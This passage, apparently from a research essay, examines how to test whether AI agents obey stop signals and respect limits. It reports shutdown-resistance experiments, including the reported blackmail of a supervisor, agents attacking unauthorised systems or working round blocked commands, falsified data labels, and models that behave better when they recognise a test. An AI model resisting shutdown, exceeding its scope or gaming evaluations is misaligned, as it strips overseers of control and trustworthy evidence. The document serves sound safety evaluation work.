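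An agent that is certain the deletion is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − *e*) by deferring, where *e* is the chance that the human wrongly stops it. It never gains by deferring, and it loses if the human makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where the agent is right not to defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

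When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it that often at random.

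This is a problem for the most capable systems. An agent that understands a database better than its supervisor will be more certain about what to do and will expect more mistakes from the supervisor, both of which shrink Δ. Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything, because an agent with too little confidence is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, and a coding agent can choose from a great many.

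Other papers have formalised the off-switch game more rigorously. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the human as knowing something the robot does not, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds players of limited rationality and shows that the human has no incentive to lie to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their version, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes an idealised agent that calculates expected values over human preferences, which is not how language models are built.

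### Shutdown theorems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent in 2015. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could get was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown or to keep the switch working.

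The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its own shutdown button will interfere with it if the agent prefers either staying on or being off. Suppose somebody will press the button with probability 0.3 if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.6. If the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, lowering the probability has 9 and raising it has 4, so the agent lowers it. If it preferred being off, it would raise the probability. A competent agent usually has a preference, because it can do more of its task while it is running.

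The most disputable assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told, because its preferences change once somebody gives an order. Similarly, a shutdown request is evidence to an agent that something may be wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish between defying a request and never having received one.

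Thorstad is right that the theorem does not cover such an agent. But the objection only helps if training has produced that kind of agent, and an operator needs evidence that it has. Thorstad also disputes a narrower claim, that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. A coding agent could break the stop rule when much less is at stake.

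Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but to do as well as possible in whatever time they get. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. In a small grid world where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, such an agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, no matter how many coins the long one offers.

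Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations an agent never met in training. They assume that every set of goals consistent with the training is equally likely. For each set that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favour carrying on, so they conclude that the agent is likely to resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained networks don't generalise this arbitrarily. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Only tests can show whether obeying an order to stop generalises as well as not stealing does.

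### What ControlBench measures

Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks with 150 in each of six computer security categories, such as mapping an organisation's internal systems or tampering with software that others rely on. Each task gives the agent an objective, a control condition such as a stop signal or a restriction, a behaviour it must not complete, and a rule for judging whether it went ahead anyway.

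An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed to yield in 63% of the tasks. Li and colleagues found that a set of publicly available safety add-ons reduced the rate to 58%, and a system that automatically manages which skills the agent uses reduced it to 59%. In tasks that involved mapping internal systems, the agent failed to yield 93% of the time without these safeguards and at least 90% of the time with them.

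These rates are high, but Li and colleagues count several behaviours as failure, including giving usable help with a harmful request, attempting a forbidden action, and continuing to plan after a stop signal. The 63% is therefore not the probability that an agent ignores an order to stop. They report results by category of harm, not by type of control signal. They also drafted the tasks using methods designed to get past a model's refusals, so an agent could fail because it didn't recognise that a request was harmful, which has little to do with whether it would halt a database move when told to.

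Each task also states the objective and the restriction together, so the agent has to work out which takes priority. Some agents acknowledged the restriction before working around it, so their failures are hard to explain as oversights. But even these agents may not have understood that the restriction also covered the steps they used instead.

### Palisade's experiments and the problem of unclear instructions

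Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested shutdown separately from harmful content. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, reports that the whole project ran more than 100,000 trials, with resistance as high as 97%.

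In this first version, the models had instructions to finish the problems and none to accept the shutdown, so finishing was arguably what the user wanted. Schlatter and colleagues also ran more informative versions in which they told the models to comply with the shutdown. This reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and it dropped to 2% only when they specified that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

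Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained most of the models' resistance to shutdown. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models that shutdown took priority and that they could comply by continuing to use the command. Resistance fell to zero. It stayed there even when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which is when a survival drive should have been strongest. In another version, the shutdown order arrived only after the models had finished the maths, and they complied every time. The models apparently resisted because shutdown would have left the task unfinished.

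Palisade's defenders largely accept this explanation but find it less reassuring. They say the theoretical argument requires only that staying on helps with nearly any task, not that models have a survival instinct, and these models behaved as though staying on helped. On this view, an explicit instruction outweighs the reason to stay on without removing it, so each new situation may need its own instruction. The opposing view is that if models reliably follow a plain instruction over the task, operators can include that instruction everywhere. A single maths exercise can't settle whether one general instruction carries over to situations its writer never considered, and Thorstad notes that nothing harmful was at stake in this one. That would have to be tested separately.

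Either explanation is a concern for the operator. The stop rule still applies to an agent that misunderstood, and the damage can be just as permanent. Misunderstanding is easier to fix, but only if the operator finds wording that works before it is needed, which took several attempts for Grok 4.

Palisade Research has since tried the experiment with a robot. In its *Technical Report*, a language model controls a robot dog patrolling a room with a large red button labelled as its shutdown switch. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Telling it explicitly to allow shutdown reduced this in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

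### Letting the agent check who sent the order

An agent also has good reason to ignore some stop orders. An order may come from its operator or from an outsider who planted it in a file the agent is reading, and an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. If a test doesn't let the agent check who sent the order, reasonable suspicion can look like disobedience.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to shutdown requests partway through a task, using a test Thornley helped design. Each trial cut off a recording of an agent at work, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what the model did next. The instructions identified the trusted operator by a cryptographic key. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the surrounding software to check the request's signature. The recordings came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs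 in software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. There were 63,000 trials, covering seven models, 50 recordings from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording.

Across all the models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues had also run the two benchmarks without the signature check, and in a separate experiment they planted unauthorised requests in the data an agent was reading. There, stopping was the mistake. The results for Terminal-Bench are:

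| Model | Carried on, with signature check | Carried on, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

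Without the check, Gemini complied with stop instructions more often than Fable, but the last column shows that Gemini also stopped for most of the forgeries, while Fable stopped for only one. This suggests that the difference in compliance does not simply reflect willingness to stop. With the check available, Fable's non-compliance disappeared. Some of that improvement may not come from the signature, because the instructions that introduced the check also told the models that stopping was one of the available actions.

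The best evidence of disobedience is what models did after the software confirmed that the request was genuine. Such confirmations preceded 61% of the failures to comply on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Failures after confirmation made up roughly 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.4% of all requests, respectively. Even these figures include some confusion, since in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the action that means "postpone".

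Biyani and colleagues also used another model to sort the reasons the models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was that the request looked suspicious (39% of failures), mostly from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check to verify it. On SWE-chat, the most common was that the task took priority (26%). Sometimes the request backfired. When one told the agent to terminate because it had used 95% of its budget, Kimi responded that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. Kimi confirmed that another request was genuine but postponed stopping because the fix was complete but not yet submitted. In about half of the SWE-bench failures, the model gave no reason. A stated reason may not be the real cause, so these categories suggest what to test next but don't establish why the models failed.

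When models failed on the benchmarks, they usually issued the next command without explicitly refusing, so counting only explicit refusals would have missed most failures. Failure rates also varied with the type of request. On SWE-chat, Qwen carried on after 18.2% of plain orders to stop, three times its average failure rate for that source.

This design could be adapted to the stop-signal example with fairly little work. A developer could take recordings of database moves, insert a signed stop signal at random points, and count any action that isn't on the shutdown list. Biyani and colleagues recorded only the model's immediate response and blocked any commands it proposed, so an agent that halts and then resumes forty steps later would pass their test. To catch this, the developer would have to keep the agent available for many more steps, with new messages arriving, and check that it doesn't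 resume without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3% failure rate on Terminal-Bench is 3,000 times the target of one failure in a million. Fable's 0.0% rate comes from 3,000 trials, far too few to show that it meets the target.

The test also begins when the request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. Thorstad describes a case of this kind from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude 4. The model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it tried to blackmail the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown.

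### Staying within an authorised target

A controllable agent must stop when told and also respect limits while it works, such as an order to stay out of the payroll system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests of whether models respect such limits, comparing GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most widely reported test, the models had to break into an assigned computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI designed the test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an earlier evaluation. It chose extremely hard problems and put a second copy of the text in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the unauthorised system in 55.4% of cases, though the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48%. Both documents give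 0% for Astra, which solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases and stayed within bounds when it failed.

The models differ widely, but the test measures judgement about an unstated limit more than obedience to a stated one. OpenAI presents it as a case where a well-aligned model "should just know" that certain actions are inappropriate. The exercise was about breaking into computers, so Sol may have misjudged where it ended. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, and cautions that results from two planted services in one kind of exercise are weak evidence about other boundaries.

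A second test used an explicit prohibition from OpenAI's coding tool, in which a separate model can block a risky command and return an instruction not to attempt anything similar. After such a refusal, Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs at maximum effort, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In a third test, the agents met barriers such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way through in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An error message is more ambiguous than an order because it might reflect a rule or a fault, and people who see one often try another route. Misunderstanding therefore probably accounts for a good deal of Astra's 19%, but the result also shows that a 0% rate on one kind of boundary implies little about how an agent will behave at another.

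OpenAI's workplace tests measured how much a written rule helps. Agents used email, browsers and sales software to carry out deliberately ambiguous instructions, with and without a policy stating when to ask the user for approval. For Sol, the policy reduced harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Stating the rule therefore prevented more than half of Sol's failures. Astra's failure rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, which suggests that its remaining failures have another cause, such as misreading which of two similar files the user meant.

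An agent sometimes faces conflicting instructions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model in a simulated environment, and a monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, the user told Astra to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code, and Astra complied by altering a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the reviewed version. This broke the organisation's rule, but whether it was disobedience depends on whether the user had the authority to override the safeguard, which the task didn't establish. When a coding agent has several supervisors, a test of its obedience shows little unless they have a stated order of precedence.

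The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether Astra was more likely to stay within a limit when it was stated clearly. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%.

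Most of the violations therefore depended on the instructions not stating the scope of the exercise. Even so, in a subset of runs likely to produce violations, Astra considered the scope in its written reasoning every time. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), including some it had recognised as automated. It is hard to describe this as misunderstanding, because Astra asked for permission and then proceeded without it. Astra also often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this affected Astra's choices.

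The institute could close the gap with a sentence because it knew where the gap was. An operator might forbid a coding agent to touch the payroll system but forget that a backup on another server contains the same salaries. Withholding access doesn't require such foresight, because an agent without a password for the backup server can't open the backup even if nobody thought to forbid it.

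## How much testing a rare failure requires

Some models never failed in these tests, including GPT-6 Astra, which attacked the unauthorised system in 0% of runs. But an agent that fails once in ten thousand tasks will usually complete a test of a few hundred without failing. A clean result is stronger evidence when it covers more trials, and verifying a target of one failure in a million requires a large number of them.

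### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails to stop with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they don't reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

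If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a coding agent breaks the stop rule at most once in a million tasks, a tester therefore needs about three million failure-free tasks, each with a stop signal. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks. An agent that just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing three million tasks without a failure, while one with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance, so in practice a developer needs an agent with a failure rate well below the target.

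Existing tests are much smaller. Claude Fable 5's 0.0% on Terminal-Bench came from 3,000 trials, which bounds its failure rate at 1 in 1,000 at best. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra. Even with no failures, a run of that size would bound the failure rate only at about 1 in 18,000, some 55 times the target. The replay did have failures, but the monitoring model raised no flags at its highest severity level, so the 1-in-18,000 bound applies to flags at that level. They cover actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

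Three million trials are possible for software. If each trial takes half an hour, 10,000 copies of the agent could finish in about six days. But a target of one failure in a million may be too lenient. If operators around the world send stop signals in ten million tasks a day, that rate would still mean ten failures a day. Reducing this to one failure a year would require a rate of about 1 in 3.65 billion, and showing it would take 11 billion trials without a failure.

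### What safety engineers concluded about software

Requirements for life-critical flight software have allowed a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

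Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is redundancy, which depends on the mechanisms failing independently. If they do, two stop mechanisms that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together only once in a million, and a few thousand trials of each would be enough. But Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the enormous test that redundancy was supposed to avoid. For example, a stop message and a command to kill the process may not be independent, because both may depend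 on the same network connection.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failure can give only about even odds that it will run as long again without failing. For example, after three million tasks without a failure, the odds of completing another three million without one are about even. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

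Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for driverless cars in 2016. The American road fatality rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

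Neither industry solved the statistical problem, but both found ways to work without a direct measurement. Aviation regulators require evidence about how the software was built. For the most critical programs, developers must trace the code back to written requirements, test every decision in it and have other people check the work. The aviation software standard DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Designers also keep critical systems simple. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if the design suits it, and reliability analysis only if few components interact. A permission gate could meet these demands, unlike a model's learned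 weights.

Driverless-car companies rely on simulation, expanding one area at a time, and counting events more common than deaths. By early 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel. Human drivers would have caused less than one death on average over that distance, so the record was almost no help in judging the risk of death, but it contained enough injury crashes for a useful comparison with human drivers. The developer of an AI agent could similarly count how often it stops late or needs more than one command to stop. This helps only if the minor failures have the same causes as the serious ones.

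### Where the assumptions fail for agents

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that their tasks come from the same mix the agent will meet in use, and that the system doesn't change. AI agents violate all of these conditions, which usually makes a run without failures seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

Trials that share a setting are not independent. Fable's 3,000 trials, for example, came from only 50 recordings. If the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the situation, the relevant sample is closer to 50 than to 3,000, and the bound is about 6%. A tester who tries each task once and finds a failure rate of 1% also can't tell whether every task fails 1% of the time or one task in a hundred fails every time. If operators then run each task 100 times, 63% of tasks will fail at least once in the first case and 1% in the second. Repeating each task more often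 during testing doesn't fully solve this. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that the ambiguity persists for any fixed number of attempts per task, however many tasks the tester adds. Failures may also happen together, because every copy of an agent has the same weights. For example, an update that changes the format of the stop signal could cause as many failures in an afternoon as would otherwise occur in a year.

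Test tasks also differ from real ones. OpenAI has tried to reduce the gap by replaying real conversations with an unreleased model and counting how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with the rates seen after release. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model was about as accurate overall.

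The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With an error that large, a failure forecast at 1 in 1,000,000 would actually occur about once in 48,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can reduce. Sample size is harder to address. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could only cover behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, which is five times the target rate for stop-signal failures. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test add a further error that more trials cannot remove.

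Random sampling also understates the risk when users search for failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Wording mattered even more. In one case, the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised another model's chance of complying from about one in a million to 19%. The risk from someone who can keep trying should therefore be measured by the worst case rather than the average over typical users. An outsider who wants an agent to keep running after a stop signal could search in the same way.

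Finally, when a developer retrains an agent after a failure, the count of clean trials restarts from zero because the result is a new agent. Changing an agent's instructions or tools can matter as much as changing its weights. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes in users' requests may explain part of this.

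### Forecasting from near misses

Recording only whether the agent stopped throws away information, because an agent that stopped may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying on or a one-in-ten chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted behaviour for each test input, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. *S* is the share of inputs that score above a given level. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, log *S* often falls roughly in a straight line as the level rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to inputs too rare to appear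 in the test.

Suppose a tester sends stop signals in 1,000 situations. The probability of carrying on is one in a million at the level that one situation in 100 exceeds, and one in 10,000 at the level that one in 1,000 exceeds. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of situations multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, here two-thirds:

| Number of situations | Chance of carrying on in the riskiest one |
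|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The tester would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet the forecast is that a million situations will include one where the agent carries on about 7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also gave Claude 100,000 different sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice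 questions about matters such as accepting a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had made that answer the more likely one.

These results assume that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source. Even then, a small test can miss a rare kind of input. If one database move in 50,000 involves an old backup system that confuses the agent, a test of 1,000 moves will probably include none of these, and the line will describe only the other moves. Better curve-fitting can't correct for inputs missing from the sample. When Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user messages marked as toxic, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. Their approach is to train the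 model so that its worst cases fall closer to the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They trained only small models, and warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

The forecast also needs each input's failure probability, which takes many samples to measure when it is tiny. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the copy misbehaves in half of the trials, and is 5,000 times more likely than the original to produce each of those responses, the original's failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They matched brute-force estimates using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The technique requires access to the model's weights, and they tested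 it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Nobody has yet shown that it works for an agent whose failure may depend on hundreds of earlier steps.

### Buying trials with staged release

The most direct way to get more trials with real tasks and real users is to release the system in stages. A developer gives an agent to a small group, counts its failures, and expands access only if there are few enough. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers before wider defensive use. This was mainly to limit misuse, but the same arrangement can also supply evidence about reliability.

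A developer can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3/*n*, so the next *n* tasks might produce about three failures, and a stage of 10*n* tasks might produce about thirty. A developer who can tolerate three failures per stage should therefore at most double the total each time. Starting from 50,000 clean tasks, six doublings would bring the total to 3.2 million, enough for the stop-signal target if no failure occurred. Operators seldom need to stop an agent, so most tasks would not test whether it stops unless the developer also ran drills, sending stop signals during jobs that are safe to interrupt.

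A developer can count only the failures that somebody notices. If monitoring catches half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many trials to establish the same bound on the failure rate. Early customers may also be more careful than later ones, or have tidier databases, so a good record with them may not hold for later customers.

Staged release lets failures happen while they are few, which is reasonable only if people can repair the damage. Restricting the early stages to data with backups avoids permanent losses, but those stages then don't test the system on data without backups. A small first stage makes an irreversible failure less likely during that stage, but one that does happen may be as bad as it would have been at full scale.

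## AI systems that recognise a test

Running more trials makes an estimate of a failure rate more precise, but only for the conditions of those trials. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, even three million trials without a failure are weak evidence of how it will behave on real tasks. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It weakens every behavioural test, including tests of whether agents stop and whether they stay within limits, because a model that always behaves well gives the same results as one that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

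*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy paper from Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from real use and adapt to the difference. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the result is then unaffected. If it does change its behaviour, the result is unreliable, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

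### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new coding agent is uncontrollable, meaning it would often ignore the stop signal in real use. A controllable agent passes the developer's test 99% of the time and an uncontrollable one passes 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such agents, 900 are controllable and 891 of those pass. The other 100 are uncontrollable and 20 of those pass. So 20 of the 911 agents that pass are uncontrollable, and a pass cuts the chance from 10% to about 2%.

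If uncontrollable agents recognise half of the tests and behave as well as controllable ones on those, their pass rate rises to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 20% = 59.5%, and an agent that passes has a 6% chance of being uncontrollable. If they recognise every test, they pass as often as controllable agents do, and the developer learns nothing from the results.

| Tests that uncontrollable agents recognise | Their pass rate | Chance that an agent is uncontrollable after a pass |
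|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.2% |
| One in ten | 27.9% | 3.0% |
| Half | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| All | 99% | 10% |

A failed test is still informative. When uncontrollable agents recognise half of the tests, a failure raises the chance that an agent is uncontrollable from 10% to 82%. Evaluation awareness therefore reduces the value of a passed test much more than that of a failed one.

Repeating the test helps less if the same agents recognise it every time. Suppose 10% of agents are uncontrollable, and these pass only the tests they recognise. If each has an even chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, ten passes in a row bring the chance that an agent is uncontrollable below 0.1%. But if half of the uncontrollable agents recognise every test and the other half recognise none, no number of passes can bring that chance below about 5%. The second case is probably closer to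 the truth, because tests in one suite usually share software and a style of writing.

### How models recognise tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two sources of suspicion that a scenario is a test. One is the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results. The other is the task, which may be more sensitive or offer more opportunity for misconduct than ordinary work. Better software can fix the environment, but the task is harder to fix because many of the risks evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models.

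A stop signal is a clue of this second kind. Suppose that one in a hundred of an agent's tasks is a test, that every test includes a stop signal, and that operators send a stop signal in only one in a thousand real tasks. Out of 100,000 tasks, 1,000 tests and 99 real tasks would then include a signal, so an agent that receives one could infer a 91% chance that it is in a test. If the developer also ran drills in 5% of real tasks, the chance of an artificial test would fall to about 17%. The agent might still guess that a signal was only a drill, but it would have little evidence to tell drills from emergencies. Souly and colleagues argue more generally that if tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks, suspicion will arise about equally often in both, and the test results will still represent real use.

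Developers don't intentionally teach models to recognise tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn tentatively attributes this ability in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly to its alignment training, and in another model to training for capability. If he is right, some of the training that improves models' behaviour also makes that behaviour harder to verify.

### How often models mention a test

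The simplest measure is how often a model says in its reasoning or reply that it might be in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model did something like this about 13% of the time when an automated auditor tested it in 2025. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. The tests differed, so the two figures don't show which model was more aware.

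Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, shows how misleading this measurement can be. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model voiced awareness less than its predecessor did. Anthropic added that further analysis, some of it by outsiders, suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. According to the critical review *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results when it tested Opus 4.6 because evaluation awareness was too high. Apollo's tests could therefore no longer settle whether the model was misaligned, though this is not evidence that it was.

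The figures for GPT-6 Astra are higher. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At "max", Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

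According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents critically, concludes that without a change of course, future versions will always be aware of tests. This extrapolates from a few models, but testers who plan for it lose little if it is wrong.

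### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can mention a test without behaving any differently because of it. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else the same. Apollo and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. They counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

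This is good evidence of cause and effect, at least for o3. It also makes a success from the same project harder to interpret. Training o3 on a written policy against scheming cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that greater awareness of tests might account for some of the fall.

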